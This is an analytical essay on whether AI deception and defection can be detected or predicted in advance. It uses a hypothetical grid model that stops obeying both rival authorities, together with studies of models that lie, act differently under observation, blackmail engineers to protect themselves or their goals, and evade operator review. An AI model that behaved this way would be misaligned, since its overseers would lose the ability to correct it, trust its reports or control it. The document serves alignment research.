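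Soares wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they could simply train a model not to deceive. He replied that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving the operators would help a system reach its objectives, that is an ordinary fact about the world. Developers want systems that are good at finding and using helpful facts, and a general problem-solver will tend to find this one too. Deception is his example of a wider problem, and the argument applies equally to defection.

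### How harmless steps combine

Soares imagines an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory staffed by people. Training has given it an internal censor that stops any line of reasoning that starts to look deceptive. The AI notices that the laboratory is slow to start on long instructions. The operators review these instructions before starting, but the censor blocks thoughts about avoiding review, so the AI treats the delay as an unexplained obstacle.

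When the AI's reasoning about the obstacle keeps stalling, a general routine for stalled work restates the problem as a network of nodes and weighted links, a format the AI has used for strategy games and routing data. The operators become nodes, and how carefully they tend to check becomes a weight. An ordinary search then finds that the AI should submit a long request on a particular weekday, after a dozen short ones.

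The AI has found a way around human oversight, although every step it took was useful and innocent in other settings. The censor had never been needed for abstract networks, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games. There was no warning during training, because the AI developed each routine gradually on problems unrelated to deception. The deceptive use appeared all at once, when the AI applied the routines to this problem. Soares concludes that a system's honesty early in its development is weak evidence about what it will do once it can recombine its skills more freely.

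Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to go wrong in some other way. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would turn to an abstract network when something far more mundane would presumably work, and Soares thought the question was fair.

The dispatch model could defect by applying an ordinary engineering remedy. When a faulty sensor flips between two readings, a common remedy is to hold the last steady value and ignore the sensor until it settles. Suppose the model has learned to do this, as its developers would have wanted. On the night of the rival orders, the ministry and the council keep countermanding each other, and every reversal cuts off thousands of homes. The model classifies its command channel as an unstable input, stops accepting orders from either body, and runs the grid by itself.

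### Nothing to find, even if prediction is cheap

Unlike Park, Soares can allow that the response is easy to work out. Anyone who ran the dispatch model on an invented quarrel of this sort might see the lockout within minutes. But they would find no feature or rule about defecting in the weights, just as Dennett's chess program has no line of code about bringing the queen out early. Soares doesn't rule out foresight, but he thinks preventing such combinations would take a very deep understanding of which routines a system has and how it recombines them.

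*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, an essay that develops his argument, describes a case that involved no thinking. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Some organisms evolved to pause replication during the test and resume it afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, organisms evolved to speed up at random, so some escaped deletion. He solved the problem by tracking replication along each lineage and removing any organism as soon as it replicated faster than its ancestors.

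The essay attributes the deception mainly to the test environment and the way Ofria policed it, and much less to the organisms themselves. It is right to the extent that no organism contained a plan to fool Ofria. But the organisms that paused must have contained something that responded to the test, and a person reading their code could in principle have found it. A system without deceptive thoughts may therefore still contain other warning signs, such as a part that works differently under observation, and investigators may need to look for those instead.

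Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, may be a similar case. One view in the discussion *There doesn’t need to be a deception module or a deception neuron* is that Cicero reports its plans honestly but overestimates how cooperative it will be later. Another participant doubted that its planner considers the effect of its messages at all. On either account, Cicero could promise not to attack an ally and then attack without having intended to lie.

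### Whether a trained aversion would carry over

Several people who commented on Soares's essay thought he had made his AI too easy to lead astray. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the AI used all its intelligence on the biology and none on being honest. He thought that if it also had an explicit and comparably strong desire to be honest, it would use the same intelligence to look for ways its plans might mislead people, and would be pleased to find and remove them.

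Another commenter imagined a business run by people who will not break certain rules, whatever the benefit. Someone suggests turning their problem into a search for a path through a set of nodes, then hiring contractors to carry out whatever path it finds. A colleague replies that this sounds like a way around the rules, and that they shouldn't do it unless they can check the path first. People can recognise an old prohibition in an unfamiliar format, and perhaps an AI could too.

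A good planner would also probably have to represent the betrayal. Deception is a relation between a system and the people it deals with, so it is one of a plan's consequences, and a planner that predicts consequences can reject the plan for that reason. In Soares's story, the abstract network already includes the operators and how carefully each one checks. Similarly, if the dispatch model predicts what will happen after it ignores the command channel, it predicts that the ministry's next order will have no effect. An investigator could look for these representations, but only once the planning had begun.

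One commenter answered that the aversion must first survive the system's reflection on what it is an aversion to. Byrnes had compared it to how a person who touches a hot stove comes to dislike touching it, and then dislikes even the thought of wanting to. But a hot stove is easy to recognise, while deception takes many forms, and training can punish only those that the developers' tests detect. The system is left with a collection of reflexes and has to work out what they have in common. It might conclude that honesty matters, or that the reflexes are getting in the way of its work. The commenter expected the second, because a ban on deception covers a wide range of behaviour, whereas an engineering goal has one target.

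Byrnes saw no reason why the engineering goal should always win. Suppose an agent cares about two things, A and B, and tries to maximise

U = log A + log B.

If the agent has T hours to divide between A and B, and each grows in proportion to the time spent on it, the agent does best by giving each T/2 hours, however productive an hour is in either. It also doesn't want to stop caring about B, because by its current standard letting B fall to zero would be infinitely bad. This proves that an agent can hold two competing desires in a stable balance. It doesn't show that punishing deception would produce such an agent, and Byrnes himself called that a bad plan.

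In another exchange, one side noted that networks learned to write poetry although nobody can define it precisely. The other replied that mistakes about borderline poems are harmless, while mistakes about borderline deception could be disastrous in a capable system. The reply seems fair about the stakes, but it doesn't settle how far a learned concept of deception extends. Language models learn from many descriptions of deception before anyone trains them to avoid it, so they need not build the concept out of reflexes. They may still have the concept without it governing what they do.

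### Lying while the deception features stay silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for deception features in models that were lying. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received an invented record of earlier rounds and the role of a hidden leader who wins if the others elect him president. Two players then demanded to know which faction it belonged to. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once. Some lied nearly every time, while Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the exact rates mean little.

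The researchers examined the models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model usually labels each feature. In Google's Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

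The team then tested Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. They turned more than 100 features up or down, including features for deception, identity and keeping secrets, but the leader of the slugs kept claiming to be a snail. The same method, applied to a feature about bananas, did stop the model from mentioning them.

If Soares is right, we should expect this result, because a model that lies in order to win needs no special part for lying. But the labels may have been wrong, as DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect. A feature that responds to passages about betrayal need not be active in a model that is betraying someone, just as a person can tell a lie without thinking about lies. The autoencoders may also have missed part of what they were meant to capture. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns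 that such methods may learn classifiers with "holes", because they are trained to use few features at once.

The prompt is also a problem, because it told the models to play ruthlessly to win in a game where everyone expects lies, so they may have processed the task as play-acting. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that the deception therefore can't be called spontaneous. A few of the features did have some effect. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make a model lie on prompts that it otherwise answered honestly. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying, but made the text much less coherent.

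In a second experiment, the team compared activations without relying on labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and the cases where it traded separated clearly from those where it refused. The features that best separated the two groups concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so they may have distinguished trading from not trading rather than revealing signs of deception that the labels had missed. The experiments give good reason to distrust a search by label, but they don't show whether a better search would have found such signs.

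### What a detector would have to detect

Part of the difficulty of detecting deception is conceptual. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), from Apollo Research, defines strategic deception as an attempt to induce false beliefs in users to pursue a goal. This definition refers to a system's goals and its expectations about what others will believe, but a probe measures only activations. Anyone building a detector therefore needs some account of how activations relate to those goals and expectations.

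Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, and there could be a similar direction for deception. But deception could also consist of many simpler states, such as a goal, a guess about what the user knows and a prediction of the reply, none of them specific to deception. Or it could lie in how the whole system is organised. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. An investigator who has examined every feature and still wants to see the deception may be making the same mistake.

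This is perhaps too pessimistic, since researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory. For example, they could try to read what a model believes and flag any statement that contradicts it. This would catch deliberate lies, whatever the motive. The method is most promising for settled facts, such as the capital of France. It is less promising for whether the council's mandate is valid, because the dispatch model may form a view on that only while composing its answer. It would also miss a model that tells people what they want to hear without keeping track of whether it is true.

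*Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) builds on a programme that explains AI behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, and notes that philosophers disagree about what it means even for a human to believe something. Detectors are also hard to test in practice, because researchers need examples of strategic deception that they are reasonably confident are genuine. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that without such examples it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a method generalises.

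Results from 2026 on detecting ordinary lies are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe built on Qwen models that detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Activations in different models are not directly comparable, so the method describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. A probe trained only on English lies also detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

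*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found much less unity. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best one for each kind after the fact raised it by 0.108. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that matched probes could do as well in advance if one knows what kind of deception to expect, but nobody knows this in an unprecedented situation. A high score is also hard to interpret without knowing how honest models score, and *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* warns that differences in length, style or language could make that comparison unreliable.

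*Rift* is evidence against the idea that lies leave no common trace. But even a perfect lie detector might miss both Soares's AI and the dispatch model, because neither lies. Soares's AI sends genuine instructions on a convenient weekday, and the dispatch model ignores an unstable channel without saying anything false.

### Reading the goal instead

In Soares's account, deception follows from a goal together with a fact about the world. Investigators who could read the goal and knew the relevant facts could therefore predict the deception even if they found no deceptive thoughts. *The Secret Agenda* is an easy example, because anyone who read the prompt could have seen that it stated the goal and that the rules made lying the obvious way to reach it.

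*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recommends this route, and *High-level interpretability* sets out a research plan for it. The plan defines an objective as the criterion a system's internal machinery uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome. The first tests used small networks that steer a mouse through a maze. Probes located the cheese more accurately from the middle and later layers of a network trained to find it than from the same layers of an untrained network or one trained to reach the top right corner. When the maze also contained a red gem, the cheese-seeking network carried about as much information about the gem's position as an untrained one. Someone watching these layers might therefore identify the target before the mouse reached it. But the researchers knew which objects to test for, and they acknowledge that their criteria cannot yet distinguish an objective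 from other information that a network uses to choose its moves.

An investigator may also be able to read a system's goal and find nothing alarming in it. Soares's AI has the goal of completing its experiments without delay, which its operators share, and the dispatch model's goal is to keep the supply steady. To foresee trouble, the investigator would need to know how much weight each system gives to honesty and human control when they conflict with the task, and what it counts as an instance of either. The dispatch model could give great weight to obeying lawful orders and still lock out both authorities if it doesn't recognise that ignoring an unstable input is disobedience.

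## The view that general values fix the response beforehand

The dispatch model's idea of disobedience might be too narrow to include ignoring an unstable command channel, or it might cover any way of shutting out the people in charge. The view most opposed to Soares's holds that a well-trained model's values are general in the second way, so the model needs no stored rule for a crisis. It can apply its values to whatever it recognises in the situation. People seem to do this all the time. A nurse who would never harm a patient for money doesn't need a rule about a new kind of bribe. She refuses once she understands the offer, and a colleague could have predicted the refusal years earlier.

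Suppose D(x, a) is the model's own description of what taking action a in context x would amount to, and V is a standard that gives each description a score. The view is that the model chooses

the action a for which V(D(x, a)) is highest.

Arriving at the description may take a great deal of computation on the night itself. But the standard has existed since training ended, so investigators could study it a year early with quarrels over warehouses and hospital beds. They would then have a way around the missing input, because V and D together would make a coarse rule, like the one for the solid patches in Rule 146. Any two crises that the model described in the same way would get the same response, whatever statute number the orders cited. (The formula does not require the network to have separate parts for D and V, only that the model behaves as if it did.)

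### What the view has to assume

This view requires a model's values to be stable across contexts. If a model rates an outcome highly in conversation but poorly while operating machinery, it has at least two standards, and measuring one is little help in predicting choices that depend on the other.

The model also has to describe the new situation in terms that its values cover. Soares's laboratory AI fails to do this, because by the time it plans around its operators, it describes them as nodes in a network. The dispatch model fails in the same way if it describes the lockout only as holding a steady value on a noisy input.

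Finally, the values have to determine what the model does. A doctor can sincerely disapprove of smoking and smoke anyway. The dispatch model might recognise the lockout as disobedience, rank it below every alternative, and still carry it out because a habit from training handles unstable inputs before the model weighs its options.

Developers can't easily check this last assumption where it matters most. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI a chance to go rogue and succeed. Nobody can safely test a model on such inputs, so developers have to infer what it will do there from what it does on safe ones. He proposes that they make sure the model follows instructions on safe inputs, make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there, and study how its behaviour generalises until they can be justifiably confident that it will also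 follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will meet. The instructions must also rule out going rogue, and he thinks writing ones that do may be comparatively straightforward. It is harder on the night of the rival orders, when an instruction to obey the lawful authority doesn't identify whom to obey. An instruction never to take sole control of the grid would still work, but only if the model recognised that ignoring both authorities amounts to taking control.

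### Training as the selection of a character

It isn't obvious why training on shortages and forged orders should produce values that extend to a constitutional dispute. One explanation draws on the two main stages of a language model's training. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of books, articles, code and conversations. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, since predicting a story or a forum argument requires some representation of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which the paper calls the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers.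 Anthropic has tried to shape this character deliberately since Claude 3, its first models to receive what it calls "character training".

On this account, every training example is evidence about the Assistant. If developers train a model to answer x with y, the model becomes more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. The strictest version treats training as an application of Bayes' rule:

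P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character).

Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it helps explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world, about a fifth of the time on selected questions unrelated to code.

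An example with invented numbers shows how the rule would produce this. Suppose that before the training the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the Assistant being competent and honest, 0.09 to its being careless and 0.01 to its being malicious, and that these characters would insert an unrequested flaw with probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.009, 0.027 and 0.009, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after a single example. The malicious character is now 20 times as probable as before, and it has views on many subjects besides code. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it and the probabilities would hardly have moved. Researchers have found that the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when they change the training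 prompts to request the flaws. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully.

Traits other than values also spread in this way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Training on plain statements about a character can also change how a model behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of German answers.

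If persona selection is right, the dispatch model's developers did not have to foresee two rival authorities. Their examples would have selected a character, perhaps something like a conscientious public official, who would probably keep to the last undisputed schedule and call for help. But the model also learns in post-training that it is an AI, and its pre-training text contains many AIs like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that answer. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse,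 and descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

### Character traits in the activations

Two studies from 2025 looked inside models for the traits this account requires. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training that made it emergently misaligned, using sparse autoencoders, the tool DeLeeuw and colleagues used in their game of secret factions. Several features had become more active. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the model misbehave more, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour. They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model. This is easier to explain if the harmful training had activated an existing character than if it had built a new one.

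Runjin Chen and colleagues instead started with three traits: evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. For each trait, they prompted a model to answer the same questions with the trait and without it, then subtracted the average activations of the second set of answers from those of the first. Adding one of the resulting *persona vectors* to a model's activations produced the corresponding behaviour. When they trained models on flawed datasets, the distance the activations moved along a vector correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. System prompts and examples in the context moved the activations along the same vectors, which suggests that training and prompting both work by changing the character.

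Lu and colleagues later found a broader direction, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing a model toward the other end seemed to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. The axis was already present in the models after pre-training alone. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved a model away from the Assistant's usual region, so a trait measured at the start of a conversation may not hold throughout it.

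These studies are good evidence that models contain some broad traits that researchers can measure and change. It is less clear whether these traits are the kind of values the dispatch model needs. The "evil" vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and a model could score low on all of these without having a settled preference between a ministry and a council. Emergent misalignment also shows that a little further training can easily change the standard, and an earlier measurement of it would then no longer apply.

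Marks and colleagues also predict that when the Assistant deceives someone, the model will represent the deception much as it represents deceptive people in its pre-training text. This prediction fits poorly with the inactive deception features in the study by DeLeeuw and colleagues, although faulty labels could explain that result. Marks and colleagues warn that traits learned in pre-training may simply be easier to find than anything post-training builds from scratch. If so, current tools would make persona selection look more complete than it is.

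Investigators may also be able to read how a model represents a situation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. A better reconstruction means that the description carried more information. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. An investigator could apply the same method to an invented quarrel between authorities, to see whether the dispatch model represents the lockout as disobedience or as noise reduction. The investigator might also find that the model represents the whole quarrel as a test, in which case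 its values could lead it to act differently than in a real emergency.

### Whether the character is in control

Even fully specified, the Assistant's values would not determine the response if something else in the model can control it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off in an extreme situation. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. In between, the model might contain a simple mechanism that selects which character to present. If that mechanism kept switching characters until the user seemed interested, it would in effect pursue the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about it.

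This intermediate case would make the dispatch model hard to predict. Training might have rewarded it for behaving like a public official when it handles orders and like a control engineer when its inputs become unstable. Both characters could have decent values, and investigators could have measured both correctly, but the switch between them would cause the lockout.

One experiment suggests that a model's preferences extend beyond what it writes as the Assistant. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would ask a question about dice, one of the model's favourite kinds of task, if the coin landed heads, and would ask for a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model was completing the user's message, not replying to it, but it still gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent.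 The preference appeared across 50 versions of the experiment, whereas before post-training the model usually gave the two sides about equal chances. Post-training had concentrated on the Assistant's replies, so this is some evidence that the preferences are general. It also leaves open what was expressing the preference, if not the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence either way about how complete their account is.

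They add that post-training increased a lot in 2025, but the account did not become noticeably less useful for predicting Claude's behavior. However, they can imagine it failing for systems that do things no human character does, such as processing data from industrial sensors or directly operating hundreds of factories. The dispatch model is fairly similar to such systems, since it reads the grid's sensors and runs power stations.

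### Which alignment training carried over

If post-training selects a character with general values, teaching a model good values in one setting should improve its behaviour in quite different ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In three fictional scenarios, a model working as an autonomous agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or its assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases, averaged over the scenarios.

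The most direct remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar opportunities, but this had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. So did a far smaller set in which the AI faced no dilemma itself but advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

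| Training examples | Size | Misaligned actions on the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The difference between the last two rows shows up in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Of the models Kutasov and colleagues compared on it, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. They report that training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misalignment on the audit. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a similar pattern. Its training included scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations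 far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. A developer would have learned little about the model's general values from the blackmail test alone.

Claude drafted the advice in the examples, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

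Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure happened because earlier safety training consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered autonomous work. Without relevant training, a model would treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs in such stories tend to. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a version of the sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

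These results are the best support here for the view that general values settle new cases, since the model was trained on advising people and then acted well itself. But the new cases were still recognisable as ethical dilemmas. Before the advice training, one model's reasoning acknowledged that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead because it prioritised its assigned goal. It had described the situation correctly, but its disapproval of blackmail did not determine its action. After the training, a model in the same scenario listed blackmail among its options and rejected it as unethical. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model acted on a description it could already produce. These results do not show whether the training would help a model that sees only an unstable input.

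### Why the same company reports that it often fails

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, so he does not reject the idea of a character. His update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more time on immediate safety problems. The reasons include incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

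The two reports are compatible if "often" refers to the kind of training that Kutasov and colleagues also found ineffective. Training on plain refusals barely carried over even to scenarios very like the examples, and training on advice without the careful rewriting did slightly worse. On this reading, good generalisation is possible but requires unusually good data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide some support. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer audits and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But somebody had already defined and measured each of these failures, and nobody can do that for a failure that an unprecedented crisis might bring out.

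What a model learns before alignment training may also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. Examples that improve one model's behaviour broadly might therefore improve another's only narrowly, or teach it the wrong values.

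The successes and failures may involve different kinds of situations. Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios present the model with an obvious moral choice, whereas an agent breaking into a computer system may be focused on a technical task. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. They also tested mainly small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at larger scales.

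Researchers could test this explanation by giving models with the advice training two versions of the same choice. One prompt would make clear that holding the last steady value means ignoring the government, and the other would mention only an unstable command channel. If the models behaved well in the first version but locked everyone out in the second, the problem would be how they describe situations, and training on more varied descriptions might fix it. If they locked everyone out in both, the problem would be that their values don't govern what they do. The models' written reasoning might not be enough to distinguish these cases because, as Lindsey reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers would probably also have to read the models' activations.

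## Whether measured values predict choices a model has not yet faced

If general values settle a model's response beforehand, someone who has measured those values should be able to predict choices the model has not yet made. Researchers can test this without a crisis by measuring what a model favours with one set of questions, then checking whether it chooses as predicted when given a choice those questions left out. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and their predictions were fairly good when the model faced a plain choice between options described to it. The results are much less encouraging for situations in which the model has to discover its options or the task never presents it with a choice.

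### From paired choices to a scale

The usual method offers a model two outcomes at a time and asks which it prefers. Researchers repeat each question with different wordings and with the options swapped, because models can be sensitive to the order. They then fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that gives each outcome i a score u_i such that

P(i over j) = sigmoid(u_i − u_j), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

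The sigmoid turns a difference between scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent.

Suppose the dispatch model has too little power for everyone. It supplies a hospital over a waterworks 73 times in 100, and the waterworks over a smelter 88 times in 100. These choices put the hospital's score 1 point above that of the waterworks and 3 points above that of the smelter. Nobody has asked the model to choose between the hospital and the smelter, but the scale predicts that it will supply the hospital 95 times in 100. If it does so only 60 times in 100, no single scale describes its choices.

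Even a perfectly accurate scale is of little use for prediction when two options score almost the same. If the ministry scores 0.1 points above the council, then by the formula the model should side with the ministry 52 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The operator would have no useful forecast of which order the model will follow on the night of the rival orders.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar formula to argue that language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Some models ranked outcomes in ways that their developers probably did not intend. For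 example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

They also asked questions without fixed options, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. This was early evidence that the rankings apply beyond the questions used to produce them, although asking which painting to save is similar to asking for a preference.

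### Predicting a conflict from its two sides

A stricter test is to measure two values separately and predict what the model will do when they conflict. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. In each conflict, the model can protect its assigned goal only by doing some harm, as in the blackmail scenarios that Kutasov and colleagues used.

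They wrote 14 goals, ranging from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harms, ranging from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving one person to die. The model compared pairs of goals, choosing which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms, choosing which was more severe. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices placed the goals on a scale of importance and the harms on a scale of severity. The order on these scales matched the model's preference for 99 per cent of the goal pairs and 98 per cent of the harm pairs. None of these questions paired a goal with a harm.

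Jaipersaud and Creager then combined every goal with every harm, which gave 252 conflicts. They described each one in a few lines with two lettered answers, and from the probabilities the model gave the two letters they calculated a margin. A positive margin favours the harm, a negative one favours refusal, and the sigmoid of the margin is the probability of the harmful answer. Their prediction was a simple sum:

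margin ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm).

They estimated a, b and c from some of the conflicts and tested the formula on the rest, where its R² was 0.558. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Importance alone gave an R² of 0.234, and severity alone gave 0.302. When they left every conflict involving a particular goal out of the estimation, R² was 0.544, and when they left out every conflict involving a particular harm, it was 0.557.

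These last two figures are some of the best evidence for the values view. The formula predicted conflicts over a goal that was absent from the conflicts used to fit it almost as well as conflicts over goals that were included. If this held more widely, it could partly make up for the missing input, because an investigator who had scored a thousand goals and a thousand harms could predict a million conflicts without writing any of them out.

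Although the predictions explain over half the variation (R² = 0.558), their typical error is still about two-thirds of the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.558) ≈ 0.66). They may be accurate enough to identify the more dangerous half of a list of crises, but not to show that a model would defect in fewer than one crisis in a thousand. That rate depends on rare, extreme cases, and R² mainly describes ordinary ones.

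When Jaipersaud and Creager let the effect of a goal depend on the harm, or adjusted for the kind of harm, R² rose to no more than 0.592. But when they ignored the two scales and estimated a separate effect for each goal and each harm directly from the conflicts, R² rose to 0.810. Goals and harms therefore seem to have fairly steady weights in this model's choices, but these differ somewhat from the weights inferred from its comparisons of goals with goals and harms with harms. Learning the better weights requires observing the model in conflicts that involve the particular goal or harm, which is impossible for a goal or harm that nobody has thought of.

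### From the answer to the action

A model might pick a letter on a test and do something else when it can act. Jaipersaud and Creager checked this by asking the model for its answer and then telling it to call one of two software tools, one of which carried out the harm while the other declined it. In some runs they inserted the answer themselves. After an inserted harmful answer, the model made the harmful call about 98 per cent of the time, and after an inserted refusal it did so about 3 per cent of the time. The probability of a harmful action was therefore very nearly

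0.034 + 0.947 × (the probability of a harmful answer).

The same two rates fitted almost all the conflicts, including those in which the model would hardly ever have given the inserted answer itself. So the model seems to have acted on whichever letter was already in its transcript, whether or not it had written that letter. This makes its answer an excellent predictor of its action, but it also suggests that one inserted token could override whatever values the answer normally expresses.

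The link was looser in richer settings. For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote short fictional scenarios containing all the relevant facts. The model still had to choose a letter, and its margins followed the line

margin in the story ≈ 1.10 × (margin in the short version) − 7.53.

A conflict with a margin of 3 in the short version has a 95 per cent chance of a harmful answer. By this formula, its margin in the story would be −4.23, which lowers the chance to about 1.4 per cent. The order of the conflicts changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 means two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). An investigator with only the short versions could have predicted roughly which stories were most likely to lead to harm, but would have badly overestimated how likely harm was.

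The form of the reply also mattered. In the same stories, the average probability of harm was 37.5 per cent when the model answered by choosing a letter. It described a harmful action in 47.8 per cent of replies when it could write freely, and took one in 73.8 per cent when it had to call a tool. This is a concern for a grid operator, because the dispatch model acts through tools but its developers would probably test it with questions.

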